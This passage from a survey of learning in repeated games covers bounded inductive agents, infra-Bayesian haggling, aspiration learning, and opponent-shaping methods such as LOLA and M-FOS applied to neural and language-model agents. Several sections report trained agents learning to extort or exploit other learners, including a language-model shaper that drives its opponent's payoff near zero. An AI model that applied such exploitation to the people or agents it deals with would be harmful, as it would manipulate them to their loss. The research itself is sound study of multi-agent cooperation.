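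On this view, every game is a repeated game. A player could use tit-for-tat in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if the other player cooperates in the imagined earlier game. But the folk theorem then applies too, so many outcomes can be equilibria, including permanent defection. Thinking further than the other player doesn't always help. In chicken, a player who works out that the other will go straight has to swerve, so deciding first can be an advantage. Demski meant logical time as an aid to intuition, not a formal theory, and the idea doesn't settle whether two players would imagine the same series of games.

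### Promises that an agent has to test

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proves a folk theorem for learners that care only about the current round. In each round, the learner chooses an action and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis in this theory recommends an action and promises a reward, for example "defect, expect 3", rather than describing the other player.

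A learner counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended action. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

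Neither condition achieves much alone. If rewards are never negative, an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it does. Coverage raises its estimates, because the agent never has grounds to reject a hypothesis that delivers the rewards it promises. The agent must therefore eventually estimate at least as much as such a hypothesis promises, and it must then earn that much to avoid overestimating.

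The theory doesn't rely on what untaken actions would have yielded, which helps in the following problem. An agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or a gamble that yields 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain reward on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the other option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the certain reward almost every time, because the hypothesis "take the certain option, expect 0.5" always yields the expected 0.5, while "gamble, expect 1" yields 0 in every test.

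Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so it can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

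These allowances can make learning extremely slow. For example, one suitable allowance gives hypothesis i on the list 1/(n × i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis would then need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate a budget of 0.5. Dividing by the square root of n instead of n would cut this to about 660 rounds, but the agent's overestimation would take longer to fade.

The agent also needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, some hypothesis could simulate the agent, always recommend an action the agent was not going to take, and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it. Nachbar's evil twin works in a similar way, but here a little extra computation avoids the problem.

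### How "defect, expect 3" can fail

When two of these agents play each other, they can converge to almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a single action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes outcomes very close to steady cooperation. This is surprising because these agents look only one round ahead, and Kang's players, who did the same, always ended up defecting.

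The proof depends on when the agents run their tests. In the following example of the construction, both agents estimate 1.5 in every round and follow a shared random schedule.

| Share of rounds | Row player | Column player | Which hypotheses the agents test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Cooperates | Cooperates | None |
| 0.5% | Cooperates | Defects | Row tests those that recommend cooperating |
| 0.5% | Defects | Defects | Row tests those that recommend defecting |
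| 0.5% | Defects | Cooperates | Column tests those that recommend cooperating |
| 0.5% | Defects | Defects | Column tests those that recommend defecting |

Whenever one agent runs a test, the other defects. "Defect, expect 3" therefore earns 1 in every test, which is 2 less than it promised, so the agents may reject it. They never test it while the other agent is cooperating, although it would succeed then. The definition permits this because a test requires only that the agent take the recommended action. Each agent earns 1.985 per round on average, so an estimate of 1.5 is not too high.

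The same tests also lead the agents to reject a hypothesis that is nearly always accurate. "Cooperate, expect 2" would be right in 98% of rounds, but it earns 0 whenever an agent tests it. The agents in this construction therefore cooperate because the schedule prescribes it, not because they have learned that cooperation benefits them. The two conditions give them no reason to stop.

The schedule must be unpredictable, because a hypothesis that could predict the tests could promise 3 only in the other rounds and never fail. Both agents must also follow the same schedule, since each must defect exactly when the other is testing. The theorem therefore shows that agents who are rational in this sense can cooperate, but not that two separately built agents would. With a different schedule, the same kind of agents would end up in the lopsided cycle, or with payoffs barely above those of mutual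 defection.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that each agent earns at least as much as its safest single action guarantees, but that guarantee can be very low. In matching pennies, a player who always shows the same side of the coin may lose every round. An agent could therefore lose about 95% of the rounds and still meet both conditions, although it could break even by tossing the coin.

### The haggling algorithm

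Infra-Bayesian haggling is an attempt to get patient players to cooperate without a shared schedule. The idea comes from the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, and a collaborator wrote it up in May 2024. Its hypotheses again describe how the other player reacts.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. In the simplified version that haggling uses, a hypothesis is a finite-state machine. For each state and each action of the learner, it lists the actions the other player might take. Both players' actions then determine the next state. If the list contains several actions, the hypothesis assigns them no probabilities, and the learner plans for the worst case.

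A hypothesis's promise is the highest average payoff the learner could guarantee if the hypothesis were true. For a very patient player in the prisoner's dilemma, the promises include the following.

| Hypothesis about the other player | Learner's best reply | Promised payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect | 3 |
| Cooperates whatever happens in every other round, and in the rest only if the learner cooperates | Alternate between defecting and cooperating | 2.5 |
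| Plays tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 2 |
| Might do anything | Always defect | 1 |

Each player starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. The two lists may differ. Each player then follows these steps.

1. Find the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Among these, keep the ones that promise the highest payoff.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
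4. Work out the best policy if this hypothesis is true.
5. Follow that policy until the other player does something that the hypothesis rules out, then return to step 1.

Every list of hypotheses includes "the other player might do anything." No observation can contradict it, so a player never runs out of hypotheses. A hypothesis of this form can be true without describing the other player completely, which also makes the grain of truth condition easier to satisfy.

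Haggling players use prior probabilities only to break ties, which can help them cooperate. The earlier players who tested for tit-for-tat by defecting never cooperated. Two haggling players whose only hypotheses were tit-for-tat, constant defection and "might do anything" would act on tit-for-tat, because it promises the most, and would cooperate from the start.

But adding "always cooperates" to both lists is enough to prevent this. Both players then defect in round 1 in the hope of earning 3. Their defections rule out both "always cooperates" and tit-for-tat, the only hypothesis that could have led them to cooperate.

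### What the players can be sure of earning

Haggling players begin with their most optimistic hypotheses, so they must be able to recover from early mistakes. The algorithm therefore requires every hypothesis to be resettable, which means the learner can always get back to the starting state. Tit-for-tat is resettable, because the other player forgives a defection after one cooperative move. Grim trigger isn't, and a haggling player who met a real grim-trigger player would probably defect in round 1 and then earn at most 1 per round for the rest of the game.

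The proposal includes a proof that, if the hypotheses are resettable, a sufficiently patient player earns on average at least what any true hypothesis on its list promises, minus an arbitrarily small margin.

The proof relies on a true hypothesis never failing. If one is on the list, the player only follows hypotheses that promise at least as much. Whenever the current hypothesis leaves one of its states and later returns to it, the payoffs during that loop must average at least about as much as the hypothesis promised. Otherwise the other player could repeat the loop forever without contradicting the hypothesis, and the promise would have been too high. So the player can fall short only outside such loops or when a hypothesis fails. Since the list and the machines are finite, the total loss has an upper limit, which a patient enough player can ignore.

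The limit is 3HN²R points, where H is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the largest difference between two payoffs. For 2,000 hypotheses with up to 11 states each, this is about 2.2 million points in the prisoner's dilemma. A player would have to expect the game to last about 22 million rounds to be sure of losing no more than 0.1 points per round on average. Actual losses may be far smaller, since the proof isn't designed to give a tight limit.

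This result doesn't guarantee cooperation. When two learners play each other, the only true hypothesis on either list may be "might do anything", which promises a payoff of 1. Every equilibrium in the folk theorem gives each player at least 1, so a promise of 1 rules none of them out.

### Passwords that nobody is listening for

The argument for cooperation relies on password hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, the other player might do anything until the learner has played a particular sequence of actions, and will then cooperate for as long as the learner does. If the learner defects, it has to play the sequence again.

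Early rounds of mutual defection don't rule out these hypotheses, because they predict nothing about what happens before the password is complete. They are ruled out only if the learner completes the password, cooperates, and sees the other player defect. Entering a short password also reduces a patient player's average payoff only slightly. For example, under the hypothesis with password CDC (cooperate, defect, cooperate), the learner's expected average payoff at δ = 0.99 is 1.95, even if the other player defects in all three password rounds.

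Unlike mutants who use a secret handshake, haggling players aren't waiting for a signal from each other. Each is playing a password of its own. If both happen to complete their passwords in the same round, both cooperate in the next, and each sees what its hypothesis predicted. Their cooperation is then self-enforcing, although each is wrong about why the other started to cooperate.

In the following example, each player begins with "always cooperates" and otherwise has only passwords that lead to mutual cooperation, plus "might do anything".

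| Round | Row | Column | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | Both expected to earn 3, so both hypotheses fail. Row draws the password CD, and Column draws CDD. |
| 2 | C | C | Both start their passwords. |
| 3 | D | D | Row completes its password. |
| 4 | C | D | Row expected cooperation, so its hypothesis fails, and it draws DDDD. Column completes its password. |
| 5 | D | C | Column expected cooperation, so its hypothesis fails, and it draws DDD. |
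| 6–8 | D | D | Both complete their passwords in round 8. |
| 9 onwards | C | C | Each sees what it expected, and neither ever changes its policy. |

Longer lists also include many hypotheses that promise payoffs between 2 and 3, and players must see these fail before they settle for 2. Their demands, the payoffs that their current hypotheses promise, therefore drop gradually, as in haggling over a price.

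### When one player concedes too soon

No pattern of play can give both players more than 2 per round. If the row player demands a smaller amount d, the column player can get at most 3 − d/2. Haggling can end only when both demands can be met at once, so the outcome depends on how fast each player's demands fall.

If the players have similar lists of hypotheses, both demands reach 2 at about the same time, and they have a good chance of ending up in steady cooperation. If the row player has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand falls faster and might have dropped to 1.5 by the time the column player's demand reaches 2.25. The players can then settle on a cycle in which both cooperate in three rounds out of four and the column player exploits the row player in the fourth.

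A row player with far fewer ambitious hypotheses may have lowered its demand to 1 while the column player still expects much more. The row player could then act on a password hypothesis that promises 1 and let the column player exploit it in half the rounds, which would give the column player 2.5. More probably, it will settle on "might do anything", which also promises 1, is simple enough to have a high prior probability, and can never fail. The best reply to that hypothesis is to always defect, so the row player's low demand makes cooperation impossible and the column player ends up with 1 as well.

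A player who could choose its own list would therefore want more ambitious hypotheses than its partner has, but not so many that the partner gives up first. In Yang and Wu's model, the football fan who became slightly harder to satisfy had a similar advantage. If both players add ambitious hypotheses, neither gains a larger share and the bargaining takes longer.

In the game where one player prefers the opera and the other football, haggling players should end up dividing their time between the two. Many divisions are efficient, but players who give simpler hypotheses more prior probability are more likely to settle on a simple pattern, such as taking turns. This could help explain why people often agree on the most natural arrangement without discussing it.

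### How much depends on luck

Kosoy and the collaborator conjectured, but did not prove, that haggling leads to cooperation. Their first conjecture covers games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, such as the stag hunt, in which nobody gains by exploiting anyone. Under this conjecture, the players will find that outcome with a probability that approaches 1 as their lists grow, if each gives enough prior probability to password hypotheses and the passwords vary enough in length.

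The argument is that both players will probably complete a password in the same round before they run out of passwords to try. Suppose passwords are about 20 moves long, a false hypothesis usually lasts about 20 rounds, and one draw in ten is a password. Each player then completes a password about once in 200 rounds. If their timing were random, both would complete one in the same round about once in 40,000 rounds. By then, each would have tried only about 200 of the more than one million possible 20-move passwords.

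The argument treats these passwords as equally promising, which is exactly true only in the limit as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.99, the password D promises 1.99, slightly more than CDC. Players who acted on such small differences would try their passwords in a nearly fixed order, so the random draws would have few ties to break. Two identical players would then keep trying the same passwords at the same time, but players with different lists could no longer rely on random timing to coordinate.

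A second conjecture is that haggling in any two-player game ends either close to Pareto efficiency or with one player getting only its minimax payoff while the other replies as well as possible. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is harder to prove. By the time the players' demands are compatible, the players will have accidentally ruled out many useful passwords. To settle on a cycle, they must also agree on which round of it they are in. Kosoy and the collaborator suggest adding looser hypotheses that allow small departures from a cycle without changing the promised payoff.

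Mistakes also cause problems because the hypotheses contain no probabilities. A player who defects by accident in 1% of rounds fits only "might do anything" or hypotheses that are almost as vague. If the row player in the example defects by accident in round 20, the column player's hypothesis fails immediately. The row player has also broken the terms of its own hypothesis and has to enter its password again. The players can resume cooperating only if their timing coincides again, and if accidents continue forever, any finite list of passwords eventually runs out.

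Players could avoid running out of hypotheses by adding new ones, such as longer passwords, as the game goes on. But some of the new hypotheses would be ambitious, and players would sometimes stop cooperating in order to try them. This would contradict their partner's current hypothesis, and the two would have to establish cooperation again.

Kosoy later called the argument informal and said there was still no rigorous conjecture. Kosoy also noted that haggling players hardly seem to learn how the other player thinks, since they just try things until something works. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts about the theory, lists new work up to December 2025 on topics such as decision problems in which the environment predicts the learner's choice, but haggling does not appear in any of the later titles.

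### Three players can lock in a bad outcome

With three or more players, haggling can lead to poor results even if it works as intended. Some players can form a coalition as soon as they can guarantee their own demands, whatever the others do. They then have no reason to change, and everyone else has to adapt.

Suppose each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets 1/3. Because 5/12 is the most anyone can get, all three players try to pair up, and eventually two of them succeed. Before the game, each player has a 2/3 chance of being in the pair and so expects to get 5/18, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 each would get if none of them tried to pair up.

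In that game, the final outcome is at least Pareto-efficient, since the third player can gain only at the expense of the other two. In other games, the final outcome can be Pareto-inefficient. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3.

| Requests by Alice, Bob and Charlie | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2, 2, anything | 2, 2, 0 |
| Any other combination | 0, 0, 0 |

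All three begin by asking for 3 and get nothing. If they lower their demands at about the same rate, Alice and Bob soon ask for 2 each, and they get it whatever Charlie does. All three would be better off if Alice and Bob held out for 3 while Charlie conceded. Lowering demands together makes cooperation likely between two players, but in this game it makes the players miss the better outcome.

### Players with aspirations

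Kosoy pointed out that haggling resembles earlier models in which players compare their payoffs with an aspiration. Players in these models don't need a hypothesis about the other player. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) adapts a learning theory that psychologists developed in the 1950s. Each player chooses actions with certain probabilities, and becomes more likely to repeat an action if it earns more than the player's aspiration and less likely if it earns less. Players don't need to know the payoffs of the game or even what the other player did.

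This simple rule can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players aspire to a payoff of about 2 per round and usually cooperate, and the row player then tries defecting.

1. The row player gets 3, which is above its aspiration, so it becomes more likely to defect again. The column player gets 0, so it becomes more likely to defect too.
2. Once both defect, each gets 1. Both are disappointed, and both become more likely to return to cooperation.

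The play looks like deliberate punishment followed by forgiveness, although neither player intends to punish or forgive. A player with an aspiration between 1 and 2 who always switched actions after a disappointing payoff would be using win-stay, lose-shift. Bendor and colleagues point out that this mechanism requires the same two players to keep meeting. In a large population with changing partners, a defector would move on before its victim's reaction could affect it. Haggling has the same limitation, because two players can't settle into a cycle if each faces someone new every round.

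In haggling, the highest promise that has not yet failed acts as an aspiration that falls during the game. In Bendor and colleagues' model, aspirations stay fixed but must be realistic, meaning each player's aspiration must equal the long-run average payoff that results from it. They cite psychological evidence that people adjust their aspirations, though more slowly than their actions, and regard their model as describing where this adjustment could settle.

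Realistic aspirations alone rule out very little. If both players' aspirations exactly equal their payoffs from some pair of actions, neither is disappointed, and they may repeat those actions forever. Bendor and colleagues therefore also require the outcome to survive occasional accidents, in which a player forgets what it has learned and starts again with random probabilities. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma always passes this test. More generally, players can sustain any efficient pair of actions that gives both more than their minimax payoffs. Several outcomes can survive in the same game, so the result may depend on the players' initial aspirations.

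Players with aspirations also depend less on lucky timing. After a mutual defection, both get a disappointing payoff in the same round, which pushes both back towards cooperation at the same time. Haggling players have no such common signal, because their hypotheses can fail at different times. However, Bendor and colleagues' players already aspire to about 2 when the example begins, whereas haggling is meant to explain how players who start by demanding 3 could come down to that level.

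## Neural agents that shape each other's learning (2018–2026)

Since 2018, AI researchers have trained neural networks to influence how other players learn. They call this opponent shaping, even when the other player is a potential partner. Players who haggle or compare their payoffs with an aspiration level also respond to each other, but they don't try to influence each other's learning.

Most of this work responds to a problem with independent reinforcement learners, which treat the other player as a fixed part of their environment. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy in small steps towards whatever has earned more. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017; published 2018) trained 50 pairs of independent learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.96. They lowered each of the usual payoffs by 3, which doesn't change the incentives.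 On the usual scale, the pairs ended up averaging 1.02 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. The policies start out random, so on average they don't reward cooperation, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in every round.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, LOLA, takes the other player's next learning step into account. Let x stand for the numbers that define the learner's policy and y for those that define the other's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An independent learner changes x in the direction that raises V₁ fastest. A LOLA player predicts that the other is about to change y by η × ∂V₂/∂y, an independent learner's step of size η, and tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step. To a first approximation, it changes x in proportion to

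∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y.

The first term is the independent learner's rule. In the second, ∂V₁/∂y measures how much the learner gains from a change in the other agent's policy, and ∂²V₂/∂x∂y measures how the learner's policy affects the other agent's incentive to make that change.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) illustrates the effect with a small ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and a responder may reject the 8–2 split, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose the proposer offers the fair split half the time and the responder accepts the unfair one half the time. The first term is 1, so an independent responder becomes more willing to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. The second term is η × 4 × (−8) = −32η. The 4 is the number of dollars the responder would gain if the proposer were always fair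 instead of never, and the −8 is the effect of accepting unfair offers on the proposer's incentive to be fair. If η is above 1/32, the sum of the two terms is negative, and a LOLA responder learns to reject unfair offers.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the second term is zero because defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so neither player can change the other's incentive to defect. LOLA can help only if policies react to earlier rounds. Foerster and colleagues used memory-one policies, whose probabilities of cooperating depend only on the previous round.

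Two LOLA players averaged 1.94 per round, and most learned something close to tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate the terms of the learning rule from sample games, they averaged 1.83. Foerster and colleagues also tested different learning rules against each other, including a second-order version of LOLA built on the assumption that the other player uses LOLA.

| Player's learning rule | Payoff against an independent learner | Payoff against LOLA | Payoff against second-order LOLA |
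|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| LOLA | 1.72 | 1.96 | 1.86 |

A player choosing between these two rules does better with LOLA in every column. Second-order LOLA earned only 1.83 against LOLA, so the extra level of reasoning didn't help. These results suggest that two LOLA players have no reason to switch rules, but Foerster and colleagues compared only rules that work by small adjustments. They noted that a player who searched more widely might find a way to exploit LOLA.

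### Two players with the same false assumption

LOLA assumes that the other player is an independent learner, so when two LOLA players meet, both make a false assumption. As in Nachbar's examples, each player's own behavior is not among those it considers possible for the other. Second-order LOLA would model a LOLA player correctly, but not a copy of itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes two attempts to solve this. "Higher-order LOLA" computes one correction after another, but the corrections don't always converge. "Consistent LOLA" avoids this by learning the update steps directly.

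The false assumption can make both players worse off. In the "tandem game", two players choose numbers x and y and receive 2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)². Each wants a high number for itself but a low sum. Two independent learners settle on numbers that add up to 1, and their payoffs add up to 0. LOLA players choose higher numbers because each expects the other to lower its number in response. With η = 0.1, the sum settles at about 1.31 and the payoffs add up to −0.82.

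A variant called stable opponent shaping (SOS) limits the second term and avoids this loss when both players use it. But Hutter found that LOLA exploits SOS in the tandem game. The choice between the two learning rules is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by deploying LOLA whatever the other deploys, although both would prefer that both used SOS.

### Learning to shape by trial and error

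LOLA needs a detailed model of the other player's policy and looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits by treating the whole course of the other player's learning as one long game. In each move of this long game, the shaping agent, M-FOS, chooses a policy for the next episode of many rounds, and its reward is that policy's payoff in the episode. The other player updates its own policy between episodes. M-FOS maximizes its total reward over many episodes, so it can learn to give up some payoff now to change what the other player does later.

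In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2 per round against every other learning method in the comparison. Even against an opponent that could see its next policy and had time to find a nearly best reply, M-FOS averaged 2.29, about as much as the earlier extortioner whose surplus was three times its victim's. The two players' payoffs were also nearly linearly related, as they are under extortion. M-FOS learned this policy just by maximizing its own payoff.

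Two M-FOS agents can learn to cooperate with each other. Lu and colleagues achieved this by first training each agent partly against independent learners, then gradually replacing those learners with the other M-FOS agent. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes how training against independent learners commonly leads to exploitation, whereas training against another M-FOS agent leads to reciprocity. M-FOS also steers independent learners towards full cooperation if it maximizes the average payoff of both players instead of its own.

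### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Two agents who have learned to extort end up cooperating, which is surprising because two fixed extortion policies lead to mutual defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain this result with three experiments on memory-one policies.

1. Shaping agents that train against independent learners learn to extort them, even if they start by always defecting.
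2. Two of these extortioners then train against each other. Each one's policy rewards cooperation to some extent, so the other gains by cooperating more, and extortion gradually gives way to cooperation.
3. A mixed group of independent learners and shaping agents learns to cooperate from the start. A group consisting only of shaping agents remains in mutual defection.

A shaping agent has a reason to switch from defecting to extorting when it plays with independent learners, because it can see them change in response to how it treats them. Other shaping agents don't change their policies quickly enough to be extorted this way, so it does better to cooperate with them.

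This also helps explain when LOLA works. A LOLA player models its opponent as an independent learner that starts from the other LOLA player's current policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the modeled learner still resembles the real opponent, and both kinds of pressure act on the player. After 20 steps, the modeled learner has moved far from the real opponent, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that two players with this longer lookahead earn little because each tries to extort the other. When they trained a new independent learner against one of these policies, the policy extorted it.

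### Shaping within a single game

In these experiments, researchers decide which agents learn quickly and which ones shape them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same agent can do both. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that read the whole history of the current game before each move. Training changes the network slowly between games. The network stays fixed during a game, but its behavior can still adapt to the other player's moves. An agent that adapts this way can be extorted, just as an independent learner can.

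Each game is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with randomly drawn probabilities, without being told which kind it is facing. Playing the random players mostly teaches it to defect, because with the usual payoffs, steady cooperation earns more in the long run than steady defection against only about 7% of them.

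Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard form of reinforcement learning. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains the network to predict everything that happens in a game, including the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the payoff Q from each action. It then multiplies the predicted probability of that action by e^(0.01Q) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the network gives both actions equal probability and cooperation looks 10 points better, the agent cooperates with probability 52.5%. The network later trains on the resulting games, and so learns to predict slightly better play.

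Across ten training runs with different random starting points, agents using either method learned to cooperate with each other. Cooperation gave way to mutual defection when the researchers changed either of two conditions.

- **Identified opponents:** At the start of each game, the agent received the memory-one player's exact probabilities or a signal that it was facing another learner.
- **No varied pool:** The agents trained only against each other. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training games between random memory-one players with games in which both sides acted purely at random.

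An agent that knows it faces another learner has less need to infer that learner's policy from its actions. Those actions therefore influence the agent less and are less able to shape its learning. Without a varied pool of opponents, agents have little reason to learn to adapt.

To test the explanation further, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. Payoffs in the table are on the usual scale.

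| Stage | Training | Result with PPI | Result with A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against random memory-one players only | Finds the best reply to an opponent within a game | Same |
| 2 | A new agent against a fixed agent from stage 1 | Extorts it and gets about 1.9 per round | Exploits it less regularly and gets about 2.25 |
| 3 | Two agents from stage 2 against each other | Both become cooperative | Both move towards cooperation, but some runs return to defection |
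| 4 | The mixed pool from the beginning | Cooperation | Cooperation |

The PPI results support each step of the explanation, although the extortioner in stage 2 gets slightly less than it would from full cooperation. The evidence from A2C is weaker because of the instability in stage 3. However, early in mixed training, both kinds of agent try to extort the other learner at the start of a game, and cooperation rises later in the game.

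Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and argue that this is enough for networks as small as theirs. The fixed length might matter more for stronger agents, which could learn to reason backwards from the last round.

### Perfect predictions allow almost anything

Weis and colleagues also define a predictive equilibrium, where PPI training could settle, as a set of networks that each predict the resulting play as well as possible. Better predictions change what the agents do, which changes what they have to predict, so such an equilibrium may not exist. One does exist if agents can randomize over networks. Under mild conditions, a local version also always exists, in which no small adjustment to a network would improve its predictions.

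If the predictions are perfect, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent best responds to a model that is correct about actual play but may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. In their proof, Weis and colleagues have the model assign the worst possible payoffs to those actions.

This condition rules out very little. Mutual defection satisfies it if both agents predict defection and expect the worst from cooperating. So does always cooperating with a constant defector, if the cooperator is certain that defecting would get it 0 forever. The cooperator then earns less than its minimax payoff, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium condition alone doesn't favor cooperation, so the cooperation in the experiments must come from the training process.

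### When two drivers try to shape each other

The case for shaping is weaker in chicken, where each driver prefers a different equilibrium. Suppose two drivers use the first-order LOLA rule and go straight with probabilities x and y. With the payoffs used earlier, the first driver changes x in proportion to

1 − 2y + 2η(1 + 2x).

The first part, 1 − 2y, is the independent learner's rule, under which the driver backs down if the other goes straight more than half the time. The second part is always positive, because going straight more often encourages the other to swerve. If both are certain to go straight, the total is −1 + 6η, so neither backs down for any η above 1/6. If η is above 1/2, the total is positive for every x and y. Both drivers then learn to go straight and crash, whatever their starting policies, because each expects the other to give way.

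Hutter found such failures in simulations of one-shot games between agents who could predict each other's responses. In Chicken, two independent learners ended up with one swerving and the other going straight. LOLA agents that calculated the effect of the other's next step exactly usually both swerved at moderate values of η. With the first-order approximation and a large η, LOLA agents could both end up going straight, the worst outcome for each. The approximate version of SOS showed the same overconfidence, which SOS was designed to prevent.

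In chicken, an agent can also gain by looking further ahead than its opponent. When one agent used η = 1 and the other η = 3, the agent with η = 3 mostly went straight and the other almost always swerved. The same difference gave neither agent an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, where both kept cooperating. Anyone deploying an agent in chicken therefore has a reason to make it more assertive, up to a point, as in the earlier meta-game between Bullies and learners.

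### From small matrices to larger games

Most of this evidence comes from games with two actions and policies described by only a few numbers. LOLA's first test beyond such games was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Every coin is worth 1 point, but when a player takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2 points. Independent learners collected coins regardless of color. With LOLA, about 80% of the coins that players collected were their own color. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from behavior.

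M-FOS has also proved sensitive to scale. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents a simplified version for larger games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues had achieved cooperation with small policies and exactly calculated payoffs. But Meulemans and colleagues found that the M-FOS training rule led to mutual defection when agents used sequence models and learned from sampled games.

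Part of the difficulty is that learners usually update from many games at once. If the other player learns from a batch of 1,000 games, an action in one game has only about a thousandth of the whole batch's effect on its policy, but the new policy then affects all 1,000 games in the next batch. Meulemans and colleagues' rule credits each action with its effect on all of those games. The M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the current game, so it loses the benefit of shaping.

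With the corrected rule, agents also learned to cooperate in a simplified version of Clean Up, in which two players collect apples that grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a nearby river. Each player would rather let the other clean, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Shaping agents divided the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with independent learners, shaping agents got them to do more than their share of the cleaning, but the learners still earned more than when paired with agents trained with the other methods.

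### Language models as shapers and targets

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to language models. The agents used gemma-2-2b, a small model, and chose each action by outputting a single letter. The shaping agent received the latest moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, and it updated its policy only after the other agent had updated several times.

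When two independent learners played the prisoner's dilemma, each averaged 1 per round, the payoff from mutual defection. A shaping agent averaged 3.96 against an independent learner, which averaged only 0.10. The independent learner could have got at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not found a good reply. The result shows how badly a slow learner can be misled, but a learner that kept improving would eventually stop cooperating on those terms. Giving an ordinary agent a summary of past outcomes was not enough to reproduce the shaping agent's result.

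In chicken, the shaping agent got 2.98 and its opponent 1.01, almost exactly the payoffs in the equilibrium that is best for the shaper. In a stag hunt, two independent learners both ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs, but when one player was a shaping agent, both always learned to hunt the stag. Each shaping agent played against an independent learner, so these experiments don't show whether two language models that both shape their opponents would crash in chicken.

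Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a way to make language models cooperate without being exploited. They first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labeled A and B, all of the models cooperated at least some of the time before training, but training drove them to defect.

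The researchers then adapted advantage alignment, a shaping method that avoids LOLA's compute-heavy second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much more reward it is expected to bring than the average in that situation. The method gives each action a training weight of A₁ + c × A₂, where A₁ is the action's advantage for the learner and A₂ its advantage for the other player. The number c is positive if the learner has recently done better than expected, and negative if it has done worse.

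Suppose a player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Ignoring later rounds, defecting has an advantage of 0.5 for that player and −1 for the other. If c is 1, the weight on defecting is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training discourages it. If c is −1, the weight is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so training encourages it. The learner therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

Piche and colleagues also tested the method in Trust-and-Split, a game in which players exchange messages before dividing ten coins. Each round, the players are privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and their hands determine which player values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. The players do best overall if they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more, averaging 50 points each. If both demand everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5.

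| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

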